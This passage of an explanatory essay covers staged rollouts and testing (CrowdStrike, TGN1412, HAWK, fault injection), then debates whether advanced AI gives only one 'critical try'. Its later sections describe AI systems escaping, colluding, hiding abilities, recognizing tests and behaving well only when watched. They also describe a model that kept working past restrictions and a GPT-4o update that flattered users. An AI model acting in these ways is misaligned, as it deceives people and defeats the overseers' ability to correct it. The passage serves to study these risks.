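A fault can also appear without anyone noticing. Suppose one machine in 500 crashes on a normal day, so a group of 10,000 has about 20 crashes. An update with a fault that crashes one machine in 1,000 adds about ten more. If engineers halt the rollout when the updated group has at least 15 more crashes than an equally large comparison group, they will halt a harmless update about 1% of the time, but the faulty one only about 26% of the time. With 100,000 machines in each group, a margin of 46 crashes keeps false alarms at about 1% and catches the fault about 99% of the time. Sorting crashes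 by cause also makes faults easier to detect, because ten crashes in the same new code stand out.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The outage disrupted hospitals and airlines.

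CrowdStrike already used staged rollout for new versions of Falcon. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out small files specifying new attack patterns for Falcon to detect. These files did not go out in stages, and customers could not delay them by staying on an older version.

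CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a version of Falcon from February 2024. One kind of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every pattern in the tests, and four that CrowdStrike released in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first to put a real condition in that field. The program that checked new files approved it because it was written to expect 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

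CrowdStrike lists the four earlier releases, which had worked on customers' machines, among its reasons for trusting the July file. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of installations of the affected type to come back online.

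If the file had gone to 10,000 machines first, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes, and the number of broken machines would have been about 850 times smaller. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, waits between stages to collect data, and reverses the release if problems appear. Customers can decide when to receive the files. The company also corrected the number of values, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values.

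Staging a security update leaves the machines still waiting for it exposed to the attack it would stop. Suppose a new attack compromises 20 waiting machines an hour, and one update in 10,000 would crash all ten million machines. A four-hour rollout leaves at most 80 more machines compromised per update. Releasing every update at once crashes an average of 1,000 machines per update. Staging is therefore better unless a compromised machine is more than about 12 times as bad as a crashed one.

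### Dosing volunteers one at a time

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that its German developer, TeGenero, hoped would treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the six infusions began between 8:00 and 9:00, about 12 minutes apart on average, symptoms began within one to two hours of the infusions, and by midnight all six men needed intensive care. Their immune systems had released large amounts of inflammatory signals, a reaction known as a cytokine storm. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land?* notes that some had permanent injuries.

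Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, reports that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated for four weeks. This safety margin depended on people and monkeys responding to the drug in similar ways, and they did not. TeGenero had considered a cytokine storm possible but unlikely.

If staff had dosed one volunteer and waited a day before dosing the next, they would have harmed one person instead of six, even though everyone had misjudged the drug. Attarwala writes that the first man was already reacting when staff gave the sixth his infusion.

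This precaution helps most when severe reactions are common. If each person has a 50% chance of one, dosing six people together harms three on average, while dosing them one at a time and stopping at the first reaction harms about one. If the chance is 1%, the averages are 0.06 and 0.059, so waiting makes almost no difference. Dosing one at a time also doesn't protect the first person.

An official inquiry led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose in such trials to one person and then waiting long enough for any reaction to appear, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify the length of the wait, and to use only hospitals with full facilities if a trial carried even a remote risk of a cytokine storm. Waiting a day between volunteers would have added less than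 a week to the TGN1412 trial.

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that the European Medicines Agency revised its 2007 guideline after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016. He fell ill after taking the drug for several days, and staff gave the others in his group another dose the morning after he went to the hospital. Researchers need a rule for stopping as well as a wait between doses.

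### HAWK, a design that failed before anyone used it

Cryptographers try to make designs fail before anyone depends on them. NIST, the American standards agency, chooses new standards through public contests in which anyone may attack the candidates. One candidate, HAWK, was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers also published a deliberately small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers.

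HAWK passed two rounds of review over two years and in May 2026 was one of nine candidates to reach the third. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 in computing fees. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance.

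HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points, by transforming it. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an attacker who found a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could recover the secret key much more easily, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find it. The model found such a symmetry, and Straznickas and Weis (2026) show that it reduces the attack to a standard lattice problem with about half as many dimensions.

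The expected number of operations needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take under four hours on one large server. The estimate for HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many operations to carry out. HAWK's designers nevertheless withdrew it on July 29. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored its security but removed its main advantage, efficiency.

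Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He said the team had deliberately pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far". This was a reasonable risk in a contest, where the designers lost their candidate but the failure exposed nobody's messages. Replacing the flawed cryptography that companies already use will take much longer and cost much more.

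HAWK's two years of review were still weaker evidence than they seemed. NIST had noted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) that HAWK relied on relatively novel assumptions, and the reviewers had worked without this model. Ducas also noted that a person reached similar results later the same week, so the AI system may have sped up the discovery by only a few days.

### Fault injection

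Some failures are so rare that people get little practice handling them. Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see whether a system withstands them. Netflix made the practice well known around 2011, after it began moving its service to computers rented from Amazon. Its Chaos Monkey program switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

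If each server fails on its own about once in three years, a team with ten servers sees only three or four failures a year, mostly at night or on weekends. If a program also switches off one server each working day, the team sees about 250 more. A service that depends on one particular server will soon fail while its engineers are watching, so they can redesign it.

Netflix later turned fault injection into a controlled experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many people press play and get a video. They predict that this measure will not change if they cause a certain fault, such as the loss of the program that recommends films. Then they pick two small random groups of users and cause the fault for only one group. If that group does noticeably worse, the experiment stops automatically.

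Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and 9,900 in the comparison group get their video but only 9,600 in the group with the fault do. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14, so the difference of 300 must come from the fault. The prediction was wrong, and Netflix has found a weakness by causing 300 failed attempts.

Netflix also rehearses the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centers by moving all of that region's users to other regions. In September 2015, a real fault disrupted Amazon's largest region for several hours. Netflix reported only a brief disruption, which it credited to these rehearsals. By 2018, it could move everyone in less than ten minutes, down from about 50. These are Netflix's own accounts, and it had also invested heavily in spare capacity.

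Independent evidence helps explain why fault injection works. In 2014 Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied 198 failures in five widely used data systems. They found that 92% of the catastrophic ones happened because the software mishandled an error that it had detected and that should have been harmless. Error-handling code seldom runs in normal use, so its faults can stay hidden until an emergency.

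People who look for rare dangers have a similar problem. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Many airports have software that inserts pictures of weapons into real X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners see weapons regularly. Undercover tests can show whether this is enough. In 2015 American news organizations reported that agents had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

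Fault injection can find only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test. CrowdStrike had used it on new versions of Falcon before the 2024 outage, but the tests used the pattern files available at the time, and none of those files had a real condition in the 21st field.

### What small trials can miss

Some faults appear only when a change has been installed almost everywhere. In December 1989, the American telephone company AT&T finished installing new software in its 114 long-distance switching centers. A month later, one center restarted after a minor problem and sent messages to the others. A mistake in the new software made a center restart if two messages arrived within about a hundredth of a second of each other. Each restart produced more messages, so the centers disrupted one another for nine hours, and roughly half of long-distance calls failed. A trial in one center, while the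 others still ran the old software, could have shown at most a few unexplained restarts.

Such faults may be uncommon. Yuan's group found that three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures in its sample. But engineers can more easily diagnose failures they can reproduce, so a sample of well-understood failures may include too few that need a whole network to reproduce.

Even a careful trial can miss harm that takes a long time to appear. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and 43 patients had taken it for two or four weeks with no apparent harm to their livers. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. The other two survived only because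 they received transplants.

A staged rollout can make a delayed harm worse if the stages move too quickly. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 users and doubles that number every month, and a fault takes six months to show. By the time the first users suffer harm, 64,000 people are using the product. The company should wait longer between stages than the harm takes to appear, but it may not know how long that is.

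An adversary can behave well until the trial is over. Some malicious programs check for signs of a virtual machine and do nothing if they find any. Similarly, diesel cars that Volkswagen sold from 2009 had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed this when they measured emissions during ordinary driving, which the software did not detect as a test.

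The effects of a trial can also spread beyond the test site. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in quarantined pens on an island off South Australia. The virus reached the mainland that October, probably on flies, and killed millions of rabbits. Many farmers were pleased, because rabbits were destroying their pastures. But if the virus had harmed other animals, nobody could have removed it from the wild.

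Finally, engineers can restore an old version of a program, but they may not be able to restore files the new version deleted if no other copy exists. In October 2018 Microsoft paused an update to Windows 10 after a few days because it had deleted some users' documents and photographs. About one installation in 10,000 led to a report of lost files. Volunteer testers had reported the fault months earlier, but Microsoft overlooked their reports among many others.

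The pause still protected everyone who had not yet installed the update, because files lost on one computer do not cause losses on another. The rabbit virus could spread by itself, so starting with a few animals did not limit how many it would reach.

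## Does advanced AI allow only one critical try?

Australia could tolerate the rabbit virus's escape because the virus harmed only rabbits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a sufficiently capable AI system could also escape its makers' control and would probably kill everyone if it did. If he is right, running such a system for the first time is a critical try.

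He made the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. His fullest defense of it is Yudkowsky (2026), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In outline:

1. At some point, people will build AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it tried, either by killing people or by taking control of the future away from them.
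2. If it did try, people would get no second attempt at making it safe.
3. Before that point, developers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to disempower humanity.
4. Those methods must therefore work the first time they face AI that is strong enough, on the strength of what developers learned from weaker systems.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that most of the danger from advanced AI comes from the lack of a second attempt. He thought that if people could go back four years each time AI destroyed the world, they would learn within a century which safety methods worked. His standard for success was also low, as he would have accepted a very powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

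AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's thesis as people losing control of superhuman AI by default. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* explains that the prediction is about AI built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, a condition the book's title leaves out. The reviewer agrees with the prediction after adding the word "probably".

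In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he asks whether they will learn enough. Critics, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had accused him of treating "it must work the first time" as if it meant "experiments are no help". One reader who defended Yudkowsky's essay compared him to a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, without denying that sales bring in money.

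### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with three projects that careful people lost: the spacecraft Viking 1 and Mars Observer, and the defense of France in 1940.

France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its German border, with the lessons of the First World War in mind. *What Was The Maginot Line?*, by the historian Kevin Passmore, describes the largest fort as holding about a thousand men and reaching 96 meters underground. The high command fortified the area around Sedan more lightly because it expected thick forest and the River Meuse to delay an attack until reinforcements arrived. German forces invaded Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands on May 10, 1940. Their main thrust came through the Ardennes forest and crossed the Meuse on May 13. Within another day, Passmore writes, France had arguably lost the battle.

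Yudkowsky imagines a French official explaining why defending against a German invasion was not a problem with only one try. The official argues that France had fought Germany before, that it would learn more as the invasion went on, and that the enemy would arrive one battalion at a time. Even if he was right on all three points, France could not have gone back to 1929 and extended its forts.

Some readers objected that the example rests on a popular misunderstanding, because France never expected the forts to win a war alone. Lyman's *The Maginot Line*, a review of Passmore's book, describes them as a means of channeling the enemy north. HowStuffWorks' *Why the Massive Maginot Line Failed to Stop Hitler* quotes the historian Robert Kirchubel, who says they were part of a larger plan to force the attack through Belgium. France sent its best troops there, and the Germans who had come through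 the Ardennes cut them off from behind. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* reports that historians now focus on the battles in Belgium and the Netherlands. One reader added that French leaders had misjudged the consequences of defeat, since they did not expect Germany to occupy Paris.

Yudkowsky answers that French war games had pointed to an attack through the Ardennes, and the high command disregarded them. His main point still holds after the corrections if the "try" is the whole French plan and not the forts alone. The corrections may even improve the analogy, because the forts did roughly what their designers wanted and France fell anyway.

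The example has other weaknesses as an analogy for AI. Germany also had only one try at its attack and won, so having one try does not by itself make success unlikely. Allied armies freed France in 1944, but nobody outside humanity could rescue humanity.

### When a critical try is worrying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people make critical tries all the time. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water makes one by trusting that it isn't poisoned. A small experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try for the whole species if there is any chance that it could set off an eruption that kills everyone. Every existential risk has this form, so people should worry about the probability of failure, which is negligible for the bottle of water.

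People also sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time, as with the first Moon landing. They usually do this by practicing where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough that the lessons still hold. Whether AI developers can practice this way is a separate question from whether they face a critical try.

Carlsmith also separates the danger of a try from its difficulty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is only pretending to share its makers' goals. If the developer's training methods in fact never produce such a system, every way of going ahead would be safe and no special skill would be needed. But the 10% reflects the developer's uncertainty about whether this is the case, so going ahead without finding out would still be reckless.

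One reader reasonably asked Yudkowsky what the phrase "critical try" adds if every existential risk has this form. The most useful reply was that in a critical try, the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. An approaching asteroid mainly sets a deadline. If the first spacecraft fails to deflect it and there is time to launch a second, engineers can learn from the failure. But if the first AI system that can overpower people does so, the attempt has removed the people who would have made the next one.

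Some attempts are more of a first try than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit with a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely. The eleventh capsule's crew would die if it failed, but hardly anything about the flight is new. He expects the first AI able to take over to be much more like the first rocket.

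### Could AI become powerful enough?

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human ability. The Go program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human player. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes increase an AI system's computing power tenfold by connecting ten times as many chips. These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is a natural limit. They are weaker evidence that AI could take over a civilization, because AlphaGo Zero could practice by playing itself millions of times and an AI system cannot practice a takeover that way.

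The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the premise. He thinks that nobody knows how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything), that it may not be possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. In his view, the idea that AI will improve itself to that level is science fiction. He expects harm more like the summer 2026 hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, which he blames on reckless experiments by OpenAI.

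Reed (2026) raises a milder doubt in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepting that AI systems are starting to build themselves but arguing that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven, partly because they do not settle whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

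That last question is still open, but Newport's confidence about what AI companies can build is now harder to share. Less than three months after he wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses that tests of their unreleased models had uncovered. Finding flaws in mathematics is a long way from defeating governments and armies, but Newport himself says only that superintelligence may be impossible. His argument is therefore better support for the critical try coming later than for it never coming. Many very capable systems might also be enough to satisfy the premise, even if no single machine is better than people at everything.

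### Four ways AI could have the power to take over

Carlsmith distinguishes four cases by how many AI systems a takeover would need and whether they would have to cooperate. He considers whether people could prevent each case from arising while still building very capable AI.

| Who could take over | Could people prevent this situation? |
|---|---|
| One AI system by itself | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
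| Several AI systems working together | With more difficulty, mainly by keeping them from coordinating |
| Several AI systems acting separately within a short time | With more difficulty still, because cutting their communications is not enough |
| Several AI systems acting separately over a long time | More easily than over a short time, because people can contain one before the next acts |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world. They could do this by spreading power widely, including power from AI, and by steadily improving defenses. This would be much harder if one system started far ahead of the others, or could quickly copy and improve itself.

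Preventing a single AI from overpowering people may create a group of AIs that could do so together. Defending a network against a very capable AI hacker may take an equally capable AI defender, and deterring an army with AI weapons may take another such army. The AI systems that hold any one of them back would together have more power than the people they protect, though many people find it reassuring that the systems would check one another.

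Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have AI systems police one another is itself part of the critical try, because if it fails, nobody gets to test a different one. He also expects very capable systems to bargain among themselves and leave people out. The first point is correct, though it does not show that the plan would fail. His prediction about bargaining is less certain, because systems can cooperate only if they have a way to reach an agreement. Carlsmith therefore suggests denying them unmonitored channels. He thinks this could work for AI somewhat more capable than people but would be difficult with AI whose communications nobody can understand. People could also rely more on simpler tools whose behavior they can verify.

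The systems checking one another would also need to be different enough not to fail together. Today's leading models make overlapping errors, but this is only weak evidence that such systems would fail together, because misjudging answers is different from turning against their developers. Still, companies that train AI in similar ways may well produce systems with similar faults.

AI systems could also push people out of power without any agreement. Suppose one escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself onto computers in one country, and later another does the same elsewhere. The danger depends on how fast people can contain each escape. For example, suppose escapes happen independently about once a year on average, and people lose control for good if three systems are ever loose at the same time. If containing each one takes a year, the chance that at least three are loose at any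 given moment is 8%. If it takes a week, the chance is about one in 850,000.

Fast containment therefore works well against failures spread over a long time, but much less well against several in the same week, which may have a common cause. A war or natural disaster could give many systems a good opportunity to seize power. One visible attempt might also prompt others, because the remaining systems could expect to share in a victory or to face closer scrutiny after a defeat. Carlsmith therefore considers failures close together in time the hardest to prevent. Blocking communication between the systems would not stop them from reacting to the same news.

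### Would a failure leave a second chance?

Many people expect AI to improve gradually, so that small failures give warning of large ones. Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still be too fast to correct. The German army crossed the border one unit after another, but the French could not rebuild a decade's worth of defenses before the next one arrived. One reader responded that an AI takeover might take much longer than the invasion, giving governments time to ban the training of more powerful models while it was under way. Gradual change helps if people can see that something is going wrong and stop it faster than it gets worse.

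The early steps must also provide evidence about the later ones. Another reader illustrated this with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, would not have shown that the full-sized bomb was safe, because the smaller bombs might have been too small to ignite the air. The physicists had a calculation that covered every size of bomb, but no comparable calculation exists for AI.

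Some failures of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would not lead to an attempt to seize power. A system might learn to cheat on the tasks that developers use to grade it, or behave foolishly in an unfamiliar situation, and people could notice and fix such faults. If there is a 20% chance that alignment fails, and three in ten failures lead to an attempt to seize power, the chance of such an attempt is 6%. Yudkowsky grants that some mistakes would be survivable, but says that a severe enough one would still be final. Disaster is therefore less likely if this objection is right, but there is still a critical try. The probability of disaster may also fall by less than it seems, because people could gradually lose their influence to AI systems that never tried to take it.

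An AI system that attempts a takeover may also have only one try. If it fails, people can shut it down, study it, and retrain or abandon others like it. The weaker side also has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. If the stronger side wins any one round 70% of the time, it wins a best-of-five match about 84% of the time. Early AI systems may be the weaker side, and they would be attempting something no AI has done before.

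Replies to this objection are mostly about whether AI systems and people are in the same position. An AI system might make an attempt that nobody notices. If it released a virus that turned out to be harmless, for example, it could wait and try something else. People also have to survive every system's attempts, while a takeover has to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 65%. People could learn a lot from ten failed attempts, so later ones might well be less likely to succeed. But one reader worried that companies would treat the early failures as ordinary security breaches, tighten their security and carry on, and that later AI systems would learn from those failures too. Some defenders of the objection thought people would take a failed takeover seriously if it killed people, but might not if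 it hurt nobody.

### Passing one critical try may lead to another

Developers who succeeded with the first AI able to take over would face the danger again if they built a stronger one. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries in quick succession, because each generation of AI will help to build and test the next, while people understand less and less of the work. If two tries each had an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%.

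The chance of surviving a long series of tries depends on how quickly the risk falls. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if the risk of each try is only inversely proportional to its number in the series, disaster is certain eventually. Suppose the risk is 10% on the first try, 5% on the second, 3.3% on the third and so on. The chance of surviving a thousand tries is then about 47%, and of surviving a million about 24%. If the risk is instead inversely proportional to the square of the try's number, falling to 2.5% on the second try and 1.1% on the third, the chance of never failing is 84%.

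Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, expects a limited number of dangerous rounds, ending either in catastrophe or with AI systems that can be trusted to handle the rest. Yudkowsky agrees that beyond some level of ability, a well-intentioned AI could easily make its successor safe, but he doubts that the first AI as capable as a team of human geniuses would be at that level. He would still count it as a victory if such an AI could keep the world stable and recognize that it did not yet know how to build the next one safely.

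People could also choose not to make the try. MIRI thinks an aggressive enough policy response could avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that restraint by the leading companies would only delay the danger, because others could build equally dangerous AI a few years later. One reader argued that a ban would itself be a critical try, since careful companies might stop while a reckless government continued in secret. That is a serious risk, but unlike a takeover, a violation of the ban can be corrected if inspectors find the secret project before it succeeds, because governments can then close it and improve the ban.

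Kokotajlo thinks developers would have about a two-in-three chance of success if a single critical try were the only difficulty and they were no more optimistic than people usually are about their own projects. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if they had several tries but little understanding of how AI works, and companies were racing one another. These estimates are judgments, and he gives no formula for them. He also describes how developers could make a critical try less dangerous. Monitoring and several independent safeguards could make a failure survivable, so the try would no longer be critical. Realistic tests beforehand could make it less of a first try, as long as the AI cannot recognize the tests and behave better during them.

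## Do lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones?

Tests can make a critical try less dangerous only if their lessons still hold once the AI is strong enough to do irreparable harm. Transfer is how well lessons learned under safe conditions hold under dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and his critic Paul Christiano agree that developers can learn something from weaker systems, but disagree about whether it will be enough.

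A rough calculation shows how far apart "something" and "enough" can be. Suppose a safety method has ten serious faults. Each has a probability *τ* of showing up in weaker systems, where developers fix it, and each one they miss has a probability *q* of causing a disaster in the stronger system. If the faults are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is

*P* = (1 − *q*(1 − *τ*))¹⁰

| Chance that weaker systems reveal a given fault | Chance of avoiding disaster if every missed fault is fatal | Chance if one missed fault in ten is fatal |
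|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

Developers who find nine out of ten faults could have a one-in-three or a nine-in-ten chance of success, depending on how well the stronger system tolerates the remaining faults. Nobody knows the real values of *τ* and *q* for AI, or how many faults there are.

### The case for ordinary trial and error

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that developers can study many alignment problems, even deception, before any AI can take over. They can build small models that fail in the ways people fear, and measure how well they understand what happens inside a model. Sam Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some failed attempts to learn from.

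Yudkowsky worries about a leap from weak AI to very strong AI. Christiano sees no need for one, because developers can keep training and checking their systems as the systems gradually improve. He compares this to breeding people for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction. He thinks people bred this way would probably have both traits across today's whole range of human ability. The breeding program might keep working far beyond that range if the smartest of the friendly people ran it at every stage. The comparison is only suggestive, and it requires each generation to be friendly enough to judge the next.

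Christiano also doubts that a very capable AI could appear without warning by hiding its abilities, because training rewards impressive results and so works against systems that hold back. He expects that people would see other AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI could invent a decisive weapon.

None of this reassures him much. Companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists. In 2022 he estimated a roughly 20% chance that people would lose control of the future to AI.

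### Why a safe test may mislead

Yudkowsky replies that developers can experiment safely only on an AI that cannot yet do great harm, and that such an AI may behave well for reasons that would not apply to a stronger one. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a dishonest borrower may repay a sum too small to be worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that knows it cannot overpower people has little to gain by trying.

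The lending example also shows that failures in a safe test can teach more than successes. Suppose one borrower in ten is a thief, and one thief in five is foolish enough to steal ten dollars. Stealing the money proves that a borrower is a thief, but repaying it only lowers the chance from 10% to about 8%. Christiano and Marks are counting on weaker AI to produce visible failures, while Yudkowsky worries about what developers will conclude when it produces none.

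There is some reason to worry that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that models often recognize alignment tests, and Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training could teach a model to follow safety rules only in settings it recognizes.

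Yudkowsky thinks the change from weak AI to AI that could take over will be much larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. NASA also knew the relevant physics. He compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but did not know why, so they could not predict which new recipes would work.

Yudkowsky's 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, uses the design of neural networks as an example of what long experience can teach. For decades, most networks used a function called a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, corrections pass backward through the network's layers, and each sigmoid shrinks them to at most a quarter of their size. After ten layers, less than a millionth of a correction may be left, ignoring the weights of the connections. Researchers eventually got much better results with a simpler function, which leaves positive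 numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Yudkowsky expects developers to reach the first critical try with safety methods that resemble the sigmoid, because they will not have had time to find the simple, sturdy ones.

These arguments show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how many will fail. Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay made this complaint. Christiano's picture of small steps is similarly imprecise, because he cannot say how small a step has to be.

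### Letting earlier AI do the research

Christiano is optimistic partly because he expects AI itself to help. It could suggest ideas for alignment, find problems in them and propose changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

Faster research helps only if safety research speeds up more than the work leading to dangerous AI. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years at today's pace, and dangerous AI is eight years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safety research takes five years and dangerous AI arrives in four. For the safety research to finish first, AI would have to speed it up more than 1.25 times as much as it speeds up the other work.

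People would also have to judge the AI's work. Christiano thinks checking an answer is much easier than producing one in almost every field. The withdrawn signature design HAWK only partly supports this view. Its designers accepted an attack on it within a day of the attack's publication, but expert reviewers had failed for two years to notice that one was possible. Checking a claim that an AI system is safe is more like the reviewers' task, because it means ruling out flaws that nobody has pointed out.

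OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, says the company believes AI can help align superintelligence, but that this is "not yet proven". That October, according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, OpenAI said its internal targets were to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that these dates might be completely wrong. A year later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly sped up the whole process.

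### Iterative deployment

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for learning from one released system how to make the next one safer. This differs from a staged rollout of a single system because it depends on abilities increasing gradually from one system to the next, and each system may reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

OpenAI announced its early language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious use. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full one that November. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into nonsense after that.

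In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said this caution came from a view it had since given up. It had expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people can) to arrive in a sudden leap, so developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were much more powerful. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one about the next.

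Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. He said that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that this approach had nothing to do with expecting a leap. He feared that, under the new account, people with safety concerns would have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted.

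Nolan also quotes outside critics. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual releases can expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, said the method works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would meet that condition. Trager's objection is central to the dispute over whether lessons carry over, and OpenAI partly concedes it, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. OpenAI also says it may limit a riskier model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model develops.

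In 2026 OpenAI built a model that differed substantially from earlier ones. It was trained to work alone for long periods, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Only a limited number of people inside OpenAI were using it, so the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

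OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on the new tests also made it behave better in use. This is evidence that lessons carry over when a test closely resembles the later use. But the restraint of earlier models had not carried over to a model that could work for longer.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost any idea, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it had also supported delusions.

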